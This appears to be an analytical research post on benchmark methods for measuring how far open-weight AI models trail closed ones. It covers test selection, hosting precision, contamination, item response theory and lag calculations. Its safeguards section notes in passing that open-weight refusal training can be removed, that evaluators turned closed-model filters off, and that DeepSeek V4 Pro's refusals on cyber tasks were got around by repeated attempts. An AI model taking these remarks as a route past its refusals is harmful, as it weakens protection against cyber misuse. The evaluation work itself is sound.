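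Partial credit usually narrows the gap if the weaker model can do the early stages, while an all-or-nothing rule can widen the gap or, when neither model finishes, hide it completely. Both models should therefore be scored by the same rule. For example, CAISI averages scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 over its tasks, which differs from the official method, so its scores should not be compared directly with official ones.

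Scores can differ slightly even when the test appears identical. CAISI's own assessment reports 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, the joint assessment published about two weeks later reports 24%, and neither explains the difference.

### Servers and numerical precision

A closed model usually runs on servers that its developer has approved, while many companies may sell access to the same open-weight model. Some of these companies store the weights in fewer bits ("quantization") to save memory and time, and some cap the length of answers.

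Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* describes how to measure the accuracy an open model loses when a hosting company runs it. The company runs the official weights on its own machines at the highest recommended precision as a reference, then gives the same questions to each host. It treats a host as matching the reference if the difference between their scores is within the statistical uncertainty of the two sets of runs. In its first results, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the GLM-5.2 hosts with the tightest output limits scored half the reference score or less on a set of hard academic questions, because the limits cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. On a test of tool use, some hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, against 37% for the reference. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

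These faults also appeared in an earlier comparison that Willison shared in 2025. In it, gpt-oss-120b scored 93.3% on a mathematics test at the best hosts, 80.0% on Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at a company that sells compressed models.

Poor hosting lowers only the open-weight model's score, so it makes the gap with the closed model look wider than it is. Testers with secret questions may be especially exposed to this problem, because sending the questions to the model's developer could compromise the test. AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open-weight models in its cyber tests.

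CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers rather than using outside hosts. It used the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 instead of the 16-bit one because Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version to customers. It also followed the developers' recommended settings, such as those for answer length and randomness. To check for mistakes, it then reproduced the developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond and, for GLM-5.2, also on the mathematics test AIME 2026.

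This is a good check for gross errors, but it cannot rule out smaller ones. GLM-5.2's score on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 2 points, so a loss of 3 or 4 points could pass unnoticed. Both tests also consist of self-contained questions, so they would not reveal a fault in how the server handles tool calls. Tool-call handling separated the gpt-oss hosts, and CAISI's software and security tasks depend on it. Also reproducing one of the developer's agentic scores would have made the check stronger.

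Outsiders cannot run such a check on a closed model because they have no weights from which to build a reference. The same is true of an open-weight model before its weights are released. Kimi K3's weights had not been released when AISI and CAISI published their first results, and they ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

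### Safeguards and elicitation

A model that refuses a task gets no credit for being able to do it. Developers train models to refuse some requests, which CAISI calls model-level safeguards. Closed developers often add separate filters that block questions or answers, which CAISI calls system-level safeguards. CAISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards off when it compared their capabilities with those of GLM-5.2.

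If the filters were on, the closed models could have lost points on security tasks they can do, which would make the gap in ability look too narrow. If the filters were off, the scores describe versions that ordinary customers cannot use, and the gap may be wider than customers would find. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their APIs and accepts that blocked questions may lower scores, but its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the effect as immaterial. Its index covers mostly ordinary work, and the same assumption would be much riskier in a test made up of cyberattacks.

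CAISI left every model's refusal training in place. For an open-weight model this can be the wrong condition, since anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. A test meant to show what an attacker could do would then understate the open model's capabilities and make its gap with closed models look too wide. The effect was probably small in these cases. GLM-5.2 never refused in a separate check on ten ExploitBench tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused in AISI's tests, but a few repeated attempts got around the refusals.

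Refusals are one obstacle to elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance out of it. AISI says its set-up "likely slightly underestimates open weight models' maximum capability", because it made no special effort to tune it for them. This makes the gap between open and closed models look too wide if AISI came closer to the closed models' best performance, but it does not say whether it did. "Slightly" is a judgement, since AISI did not measure what more tuning would have achieved. The effect could be larger than AISI thinks, because one prompt improved GLM-5.2's performance in mathematics by 5 to 10%, and two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

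### Equal conditions or best conditions?

Testers disagree about whether to give every model the same set-up or the one that suits it best. ARC Prize argues that its Standard harness, a shared, minimal interface, lets readers compare models from different developers. It thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through such an interface. Using the same set-up also protects against selection, because a developer that tries ten harnesses and publishes the best score benefits from chance, just as it would by testing ten variants of a model and publishing the best.

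OpenAI recommends that testers use the settings it uses in its own products. OpenAI sells those products, but its recommendation is right, because a harness that deletes a model's reasoning after every move handicaps the model in a way the products don't. A low score in that harness is weak evidence of how useful the model is.

Most testers standardize some settings and follow developers' recommendations for others. Artificial Analysis promises "identical conditions", yet it uses the temperature (the amount of randomness in the answers) that each developer recommends, and lets each reasoning model write as much as its developer allows. CAISI fixes the agent and the token budget for most of its agentic tasks but follows the open-weight developers' advice on other settings. These compromises seem sensible, because running two models at the same temperature puts one at a disadvantage if it works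 badly at that temperature.

Whether to use equal conditions or a model's best conditions depends on what the comparison is for. Someone who wants to know how well DeepSeek trains its models compared with Anthropic should prefer equal conditions, because a better harness can raise a model's score without any improvement in training. A government that wants to know what attackers could do with downloaded weights needs the open-weight model's best conditions, because attackers can keep tuning it for as long as they like.

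The best conditions for an open-weight model are harder to find, however. OpenAI builds the harness for its own models and knows how it trained them. Users of an open-weight model may discover a better prompt or harness months after its release, so an early test can measure the closed model near its best and the open one well below it. ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds of score, each clearly labelled. This will help measure the gap between closed and open-weight models only if someone puts as much work into the open-weight model's harness as OpenAI put into Astra's.

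## Why public and private tests show different gaps

Even when one tester runs every model under the same conditions, the size of the gap depends on which tests the comparison includes. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro, its open-weight model of April 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, closed models released about two months earlier. In CAISI's results, it matched GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

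### How far the results diverge

CAISI ran V4 Pro and three closed models on nine tests. The results, in per cent:

| Test | Tasks | Access | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | rewriting software tools in another language | private | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | semi-private | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | security puzzles | public | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
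| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | public | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience | hard science problems | public | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond | doctoral-level science questions | public | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | public | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | public | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | competition mathematics | public | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |

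V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2, and it trails GPT-5.5 by more than 30 on both. On the seven public tests, it trails Opus 4.6 by an average of only 1.4 points and GPT-5.5 by 9, and it beats Opus 4.6 on all three sets of mathematics problems.

CTF-Archive-Diamond doesn't fit this pattern. Its tasks are public, yet V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 39 points, more than on either of the tests with withheld tasks. (CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score there from a sample of the tasks.) DeepSeek's report didn't include CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench or ARC-AGI-2, so part of the difference between two months and eight could come from DeepSeek's choice of which tests to report.

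That can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also looks close to the frontier on tests that DeepSeek didn't choose. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares models by an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which relied mostly on public tests. On that index, V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap on record.

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found a similar split over a longer period. For each of a series of scores, it measured the time between the first closed model reaching that score and the first open-weight model doing so, which gave about 110 measurements. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. Epoch AI, a research group whose index combines many benchmarks, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

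In that analysis, the gap on both sets of benchmarks was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and then grew. The shared trend suggests that public tests track real differences between models, even if they understate them. But the two sets also contain different kinds of tests. The public set includes MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics), which are old tests on which models already score close to the maximum, and many of the scores were reported by the developers themselves. The private set includes FrontierMath and long software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete.

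The dispute over GLM-5.2 concerned only coding. Z.ai described its model as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" on standard coding benchmarks at similar token use. On PortBench, CAISI measured 41.7% for GLM-5.2 (standard error 4.5 points) and 60.7% for Opus 4.8 (standard error 4.0 points). The 19-point difference is about three times its standard error of 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro, an open-weight model two months older.

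CAISI's results on a public benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, also cast doubt on Z.ai's claim. CAISI measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 87.1% for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 even scored below the 79% that CAISI had measured for the older Opus 4.6. Part of the difference between Z.ai's claim and CAISI's results therefore comes from which coding tests were used or how they were run, rather than from the secrecy of the tasks.

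### The index change of October 2026

Artificial Analysis has moved its index toward private tests in steps. In September 2026, it doubled their share of the weighting to 40% to stop developers from gaming the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On October 27, it announced version 5 as the first with a majority of private datasets (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The share is now 60%, counting tests with public questions but hidden answers, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (IT之家, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader under version 4.3 and 12 points behind under version 5, according to the same article.

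The 12-point gap is between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46. But Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights at the time, according to Artificial Analysis. The best models with released weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32. They were 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and also behind Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36.

Moonshot published the weights on November 5, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. From then on, the gap of 12 was between Opus 5.5 and an open-weight model. But Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken Opus 5.5 on October 28, so the gap to the leader was probably somewhat more than 12.

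IT之家 attributes the wider gap to the removal of scores that developers had inflated by optimising for public question banks. The individual tests give little support to this explanation, because the two on which Kimi K3.1 Pro trails most, according to IT之家, are not private. Kimi scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert-level academic questions, against 68% for Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which consists of scientific tasks on a computer's command line, it scored 34% against 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

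A rough calculation shows how much the public tests contribute. Artificial Analysis publishes the weights of the nine tests in the index. The tests with private tasks or hidden answers appear to be AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience, FrontierCode 2.0, CritPt and AutomationBench-AA, whose weights add up to 60%. For the other four, Moonshot has published scores for its own model and for Opus 5.5:

| Public test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Weight | Contribution to the gap (points) |
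|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 38.1 | 63.3 | 15% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 39.4 | 60.9 | 10% | 2.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 10% | 0.1 |
| GDP.pdf | 34.6 | 30.6 | 5% | −0.2 |

The public tests thus account for about 5.8 of the 12 points, almost half, although they have only 40% of the weight. The weighted average gap is about 14 points on the public tests and about 10 on the private ones. These figures are approximate because Moonshot's scores sometimes differ from Artificial Analysis's by several points, but using Artificial Analysis's scores for HLE-Diamond would raise the public tests' share further. On this evidence, the private tests can't be the main reason for the wider gap.

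An average also makes such patterns hard to see. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, warns in the newsletter Interconnects that an average can hide one test on which models differ dramatically. He bet that the index at the time was somewhat unrepresentative of the true frontier, and doubted that open models were closer to closed ones than ever.

### Hard tests and tests near their ceiling

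Artificial Analysis changed the difficulty and type of its tests along with their privacy. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its index toward harder agentic tasks. In September it dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly reached its ceiling, then replaced a customer-service test with AutomationBench-AA, a private set of office workflows. If the gap widens after such changes, harder tasks may be the cause.

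CAISI's results show how strong this effect can be. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, and every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore

3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

times those of V4 Pro. Take tasks that V4 Pro solves 44% of the time, its average on PortBench. Its odds are 0.44/0.56, or 0.79. Multiplying by 12.5 gives 9.8, which is a success rate of 91% and a gap of 47 points. On tasks that V4 Pro solves 96% of the time, the same multiplication raises the odds from 24 to 300 and the success rate to 99.7%, a gap of less than 4 points. Real tests mix easy and hard tasks, so the measured gaps are different, but the same advantage can look more than ten times larger on a hard test than on an easy one.

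Comparing odds of success instead of points removes much of this distortion. GPT-5.5's odds are 4.5 times V4 Pro's on PortBench, 4.4 times on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.2 times on CTF-Archive-Diamond. On GPQA Diamond, where the gap is only 6 points, they are 2.7 times as high. On SMT 2025, a 3-point gap corresponds to a ratio of about 4, though this ratio is very uncertain because the test has only 58 problems. The models may therefore differ greatly in ability on some tests where their scores are close.

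The ceiling can't explain every result. GPT-5.5's odds of success are only 1.5 times V4 Pro's on SWE-bench Verified and 1.3 times on FrontierScience. Neither test had reached its limit, since Claude Mythos Preview later scored 90% and 83% on them. V4 Pro is also ahead of Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics sets, and a ceiling can shrink a lead but not reverse it. V4 Pro may be better at competition mathematics, or it may have had more practice on such problems.

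If DeepSeek had inflated its public scores in a way that closed developers had not, V4 Pro should do worse on private tests than a closed model with similar public scores. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, is one such model. V4 Pro averages 88% on the public tests, excluding CTF-Archive-Diamond, and GPT-5.4 mini averages 85%. On PortBench they score 44% and 41%, so V4 Pro keeps its small lead. Opus 4.6 averages 87% on the same public tests but scores 60% on PortBench.

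The public tests therefore miss about as large a difference between two closed models as between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6. This is evidence that these tests separate models of this level poorly, whichever company made the models. It isn't conclusive, because it rests on one small model, and OpenAI may have trained that model to do well on well-known tests.

The index allows a similar check using the same weights at different effort settings. Between its lowest and highest settings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 points under version 4.3 and 29 under version 5. The range for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol doubled from 10 points to 20. A model's training data is the same at every setting, so the new tests seem to spread scores out by a factor of 1.5 to 2 even without any difference in contamination. That would widen a 3-point gap to 6 points at most, leaving at least half of the 12 points unexplained. The check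 is imperfect because a model needs little effort to give an answer it remembers, so memorised answers could have narrowed the range under the older version.

### Contamination and training for the test

Besides contamination, training aimed at a known type of test can make a public score overstate ability. A developer might train a model on thousands of software repairs similar to those in SWE-bench Verified without using any of the test questions. The higher score is partly legitimate, because this training does make the model better at software repair. Lambert expects open models to stay close to closed ones in coding because developers have plenty of public code to train on and can check automatically whether the model's code works.

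Testers could distinguish narrow training on similar tasks from contamination by writing new questions of the same type. A contaminated model should lose points on them, while a narrowly trained model should keep its score. If the testers then changed the type of task but kept the skill and difficulty the same, the narrowly trained model should lose points too. PortBench can't distinguish the two explanations, because its tasks are both secret and of a different type from those in SWE-bench Verified.

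A benchmark with a public and a private half comes closer to the necessary experiment. AutomationBench, a test by the software company Zapier, has a public repository, and Artificial Analysis runs AutomationBench-AA on 657 held-out tasks from the same test. If the two halves are equally difficult and scores drop more for open-weight models than for closed ones from the public half to the private half, contamination is the likely cause. If each model scores about the same on both halves, contamination is unlikely, though developers could still have trained models specifically for office workflows.

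Whether a task was public when the model was trained may matter more than whether it is public now. No developer could have trained a model on a question published after its training data was complete, so a new public test is initially as safe from contamination as a private one, though it gradually becomes less safe. Newness may help explain why Terminal-Bench-Science, still at version 0.1, separates open and closed models so clearly. The gap on HLE-Diamond is harder to explain this way, because that test appears to be a selection from Humanity's Last Exam, an older public set of questions. In Moonshot's results, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 9 points behind Opus 5.5 on the full exam and more than 21 behind on HLE-Diamond, both without tools.

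Searching the training data would be the most direct check for contamination, and the K2 family of fully open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University makes this possible. With *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team published its pre-training data and the code for the later stages, along with a paper that covers the removal of benchmark questions. The team also reports that it chose its mix of pre-training data by predicted benchmark scores. Outsiders could search that data for test questions and then compare the model's public and private scores. The largest K2-Horizon model does well for its size on agentic and coding tests. Its main gap is in expert-level science, both on Humanity's Last Exam, which has public questions, and on CritPt, which has hidden answers. The weakness therefore seems to depend more on the subject than on whether test material is hidden.

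Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, may also explain uneven results. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 came close to closed models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind in mathematics and in a British test of cyber skills, and suggests distillation as a possible cause. A distilled model might copy the original's performance on the types of task in its training examples but gain less elsewhere. The scores alone can't establish this, since ordinary training with an emphasis on coding would produce a similar pattern.

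### Where open-weight models lead

Open-weight models can do well on private tests, which we wouldn't expect if those tests always exposed inflated scores. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3 first on AutomationBench-AA, with 53%. On AA-Briefcase, a private test in which models work on multi-week business projects, Kimi K3 came second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3's weights, but did so later that month.

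Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has kept the lead on AutomationBench-AA, at least in Moonshot's own table, where it scores 73.3% and Opus 5.5 scores 69.5%. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has also beaten some strong closed models on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. It scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 25.7%, though Opus 5.5 had the best score.

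Kimi models have also led some public tests and leaderboards. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest in Artificial Analysis's results. In July, *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026) reported that Arena.ai had ranked Kimi K3 first for building web interfaces, and that Vals AI, another testing firm, had placed it second overall, behind Fable 5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single figure for the gap does not show these differences between tasks.

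Open-weight models do less well in results from actual use. Agent Arena ranks models on people's long tasks, using signs such as confirmations that a task is done, complaints and failed commands. After more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model but only 13th overall, according to IT之家. Users bring their own tasks, so a developer can hardly have trained on the exact questions. However, the rank may exaggerate the gap if closed developers have several versions of the same model above it.

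### Objections to the private tests

Some private tests may favor closed models. Two versions of FrontierMath and two of ARC-AGI make up half of the private set in the analysis of 17 benchmarks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to problems from it. If that access helped OpenAI's models, closed models reached each score earlier than they otherwise would have, and the gap looks wider than it is.

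To test a closed model on ARC-AGI, testers must send the tasks through its API, where the company that runs the model could record them. The same applies to PortBench, since CAISI ran only the Chinese models on its own servers. This doesn't show that any company trained on the tasks, and a single exposure is much less useful to a developer than a public set of questions with answers. But exposure could widen the private gap, as could poor hosting of open-weight models, so the gap on tasks that no developer has seen could be smaller than the private results suggest.

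Outsiders also can't inspect private tasks for errors or unfair requirements. They know that PortBench scores each rewritten tool by the share of hidden test cases it passes, but not which tools and languages CAISI chose or whether the hidden cases require behavior that the instructions leave unclear. CAISI has said it will publish a detailed description. Until then, the best support for PortBench is that ARC-AGI-2, made by a separate organisation, gives almost the same ratio of GPT-5.5's odds to V4 Pro's.

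Another reason for caution is that CAISI is an American government body comparing American models with Chinese ones. Its reports do contain results that favor the Chinese models. It found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, and published mathematics scores on which V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 match or beat Anthropic's models. A national bias would be more likely to affect the choice of tests than the scores.

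If CAISI committed to its suite in advance, as it says, it couldn't have dropped the tests on which V4 Pro did well. But the suite could still have favored American models from the start, and CAISI developed two of the three tests with the largest gaps. CAISI's chart comparing its results with DeepSeek's is less balanced than the full suite, because it shows only tests on which V4 Pro lags.

The measured gap also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI gave each of five subject areas equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only current test of abstract reasoning, counted for as much as three mathematics tests combined. Weighting each test equally would have given more weight to the tests on which the models nearly tied. Two months later, CAISI's table of results for GLM-5.2 omitted ARC-AGI-2 and included a new public test, ExploitBench. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a model about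 six months older. The narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may therefore partly reflect the different tests, as well as any progress by Chinese developers.

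## How a score gap becomes a lag in months

To measure how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones, a tester needs the scores and release dates of past closed models, and a rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up with one of them. The same scores can give a lag of four months under one rule and six months under another.

### Threshold crossing

The simplest method works on one benchmark at a time. The 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks used it as follows:

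1. Fix a series of score levels, usually 5%, 10%, 15% and so on.
2. For each level, start a clock on the release date of the first closed model to reach it.
3. Stop the clock on the release date of the first open-weight model to reach it.
4. If the same two models start and stop the clock at several levels of a benchmark, count them only once.

For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. It was the first model to pass several score levels on various benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same levels on January 20, 2025, so the lag at those levels was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

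The method assumes that every important model took every test, which is rarely true. If the closed model that would have passed a level first was never tested, the lag is measured from a later model and comes out too short. If the missing model is open-weight, the lag comes out too long. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether a missing model would have changed each result, and the analysts overruled it several times, always to keep a measurement it would have dropped. Using a single benchmark avoids some of these judgements but leaves few measurements. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which draws such a timeline for the private coding test WeirdML, warns that it extrapolates from very little data.

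Luck also affects the result, because the first model to reach a given score has often scored above its true ability. Suppose scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a benchmark includes five equally good closed models and two equally good open-weight ones. On average, the best closed score will be 2.3 points too high and the best open-weight score 1.1 points too high. If both frontiers rise by a point a month, this adds about 1.2 months to the measured lag. Most benchmarks include more closed models than open-weight ones, so threshold crossing probably overstates the lag somewhat.

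An open-weight model can also pass several levels at once. Suppose closed models reach 50% in January, 60% in April and 70% in July, and the best open-weight score jumps from 45% to 70% in September. The new open-weight model passes the three levels 8, 5 and 2 months after the closed models did, so threshold crossing gives an average lag of 5 months. Using only the new model's own score gives a lag of 2 months. The 5-month figure measures how long users of open-weight models waited, on average, for the abilities they have just gained, while the 2-month figure measures how far behind they are now.

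In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looks only at each new model's own score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. He uses this index because the tests in the better-known Intelligence Index change from version to version. For each major open-weight release, he counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or higher score to when the weights became public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026.

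### Looking backward and looking forward

By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Neither model had changed, but 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model is released, so an estimate made on release day gives the smallest lag. If open-weight developers set a new record every 60 days and were always 64 days behind on release day, the lag would average 94 days.

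All of these lags are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the best closed model was as good as today's best open-weight model, and anyone with the scores can calculate them. A forward-looking lag is the time open-weight developers will take to match today's best closed model. On December 3, the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points on the Progress Index against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody could know then when an open-weight model would reach 368.

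The backward-looking lag also doesn't depend on how far closed models have advanced since the match. If Fable 5.2 had scored 500, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been 93 days behind. A sudden jump by closed developers immediately widens the gap in points, but it affects this lag only later, and only if open-weight developers take longer than usual to match it.

The forward-looking lag comes out too short if it is estimated only from recent closed models that already have an open-weight match. Suppose open-weight developers take 4 months to match half of all closed models and 12 months to match the other half, an average of 8 months. Among closed models less than six months old, only those that took 4 months to match have a match, so the average known lag is 4 months. The analysis of 17 benchmarks avoids this by assigning each lag to the date of the open-weight release.

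People who use lags for planning usually need the forward-looking kind. AISI describes the gap in cyber capabilities as time for defenders to prepare before attackers get today's best capabilities without safeguards. But its estimate of 4 to 7 months is backward-looking. AISI matched open-weight models to closed ones released between November 2025 and February 2026, before the large jumps in cyber capability that it measured in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI acknowledges that its result can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

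### Item response theory

Threshold crossing treats each benchmark separately. Item response theory (IRT) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Psychologists developed it for exams, to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. CAISI uses the simplest version, in which each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The model's probability of solving the task is

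p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model's odds of success on a task, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. When we divide one model's odds by another's on the same task, δ cancels out and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂), so in this theory the ratio of two models' odds is the same on every task.

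CAISI chooses the ability and difficulty values that best reproduce a large table of which models solved which tasks. The models do not all have to take the same tests. If some models took both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, so CAISI can compare a model that took only the old one with a model that took only the new one. For its May 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, including older benchmarks that it no longer runs on new models. It weighted the five subject areas equally, and the benchmarks within each area equally.

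CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten. V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of

10^((1260 − 800) / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are 14 to 1, a success rate of 93%. The previous section's factor of 12.5 is lower because it uses CAISI's rounder statement that 200 points triple the odds. Each score has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the 95% range is about 420 to 500 points for the difference and about 11 to 18 for the factor.

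A 400-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A caption in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* instead describes it as a tenfold jump in the probability. The two are nearly the same for very hard tasks, where 400 points raise a success rate of 1% to about 9%, but if a model already solves a task half the time, 400 points raise its success rate only to 91%.

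On the separate benchmarks, GPT-5.5's odds of success were at most about five times V4 Pro's, well below the factor of 14. Much of the difference comes from averaging tasks of unequal difficulty. Suppose V4 Pro solves half the tasks in a test 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. Multiplying its odds by 14 gives success rates of 99% and 61%, for an average of 80%. The odds calculated from these two averages differ by a factor of only 4, close to CAISI's results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. On SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience, the factors were only 1.5 and 1.3. Only a very extreme mix of tasks would produce factors that small, so a single ability score probably describes the models' performance on these two tests poorly.

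CAISI converts ability scores to months by plotting them against release dates. This is how it matched V4 Pro to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI also fits a straight line for each country through the scores of the models that set national records, starting with OpenAI's o1 in its July assessment. The horizontal distance between the American and Chinese lines gives another estimate of the lag. The closed frontier rose from about 800 points to 1,260 in 8.5 months, an average of 54 points a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points in V4 Pro's score changes the lag by about half a month.

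### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, also places models on one scale. The post *how far do open weights trail the frontier* prefers the ECI to Artificial Analysis's index because the ECI uses item response theory (IRT). The post also shows that lags calculated from the two indexes can differ noticeably.

The ECI differs from CAISI's scale mainly in its data. CAISI itself ran the models in its tables and fits results on individual tasks. Epoch AI fits whole-benchmark scores from many benchmarks, so the ECI covers far more models, but a model needs enough public results to get a score. In October 2025 Epoch AI could not yet score gpt-oss-120b or MiniMax-M2, and it warned that their absence probably made the latest gap look too large.

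The units differ too. CAISI defines its points by odds, while Epoch explains a distance on the ECI by naming two models the same distance apart. Epoch's October 2025 table gives exactly 130 to the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, which suggests that Epoch uses those two models to fix the scale. The other scores change when Epoch refits the index. OpenAI's o3 had 144 points in October 2025 and 147 in May 2026, so scores from different editions can't be reliably compared.

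We can also use the October 2025 edition to check Amodei's claim that DeepSeek-V3 was close to American models 7 to 10 months older. V3 scores 132.3, between the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 (130.0) and that of October 2024 (133.6). The closed frontier passed V3's level on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. V3 came out 105 days later, a lag of 3.5 months. It came out 65 days after the October Sonnet, the first Anthropic model to pass its level. Differences of a point or two are within the index's margin of error, but neither lag is close to 7 months. Amodei's estimate was longer because he counted from training dates and apparently had the June version in mind.

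### How can eight points be four months?

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 8 ECI points since January, a gap it compared to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models 8.5 months apart, but Epoch put the average lag at four months.

Both figures follow from Epoch's method. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far. It then found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and counted the days since. To test significance, it drew many random samples from its benchmark scores and refitted the index to each one. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with a closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples.

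An open-weight model exactly as good as GPT-5 and released on the same day as GPT-5.5, April 23, 2026, would be 8.2 points behind GPT-5.5. GPT-5 was the best closed model on the index from August 7 until November 18, 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch's rule counts the lag from November 18, when a closed model first beat GPT-5's score, which gives 5.1 months. Counting from August 7 would give 8.5 months, because it would include the 3.4 months that GPT-5 spent in the lead.

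The 5% rule shortens the lag further. If the imaginary model also scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 5% of the samples, Epoch would count only from February 5, 2026, when better closed models came out, and the lag would be 2.5 months. According to Epoch, the average lag rises from four months to six if the open-weight model's best-estimate score must be higher than the closed model's.

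Under that stricter rule, however, tiny differences in score can have large effects. These are the open-weight models that took the lead on the ECI between January and April 2026, according to the scores in Epoch's table:

| Model | Release | ECI | First closed model with a higher score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27 | 148.22 | GPT-5 (150.00) | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.1 | April 7 | 149.94 | GPT-5 (150.00) | 8.0 months |
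| Kimi K2.6 | April 20 | 151.60 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.45) | 5.0 months |

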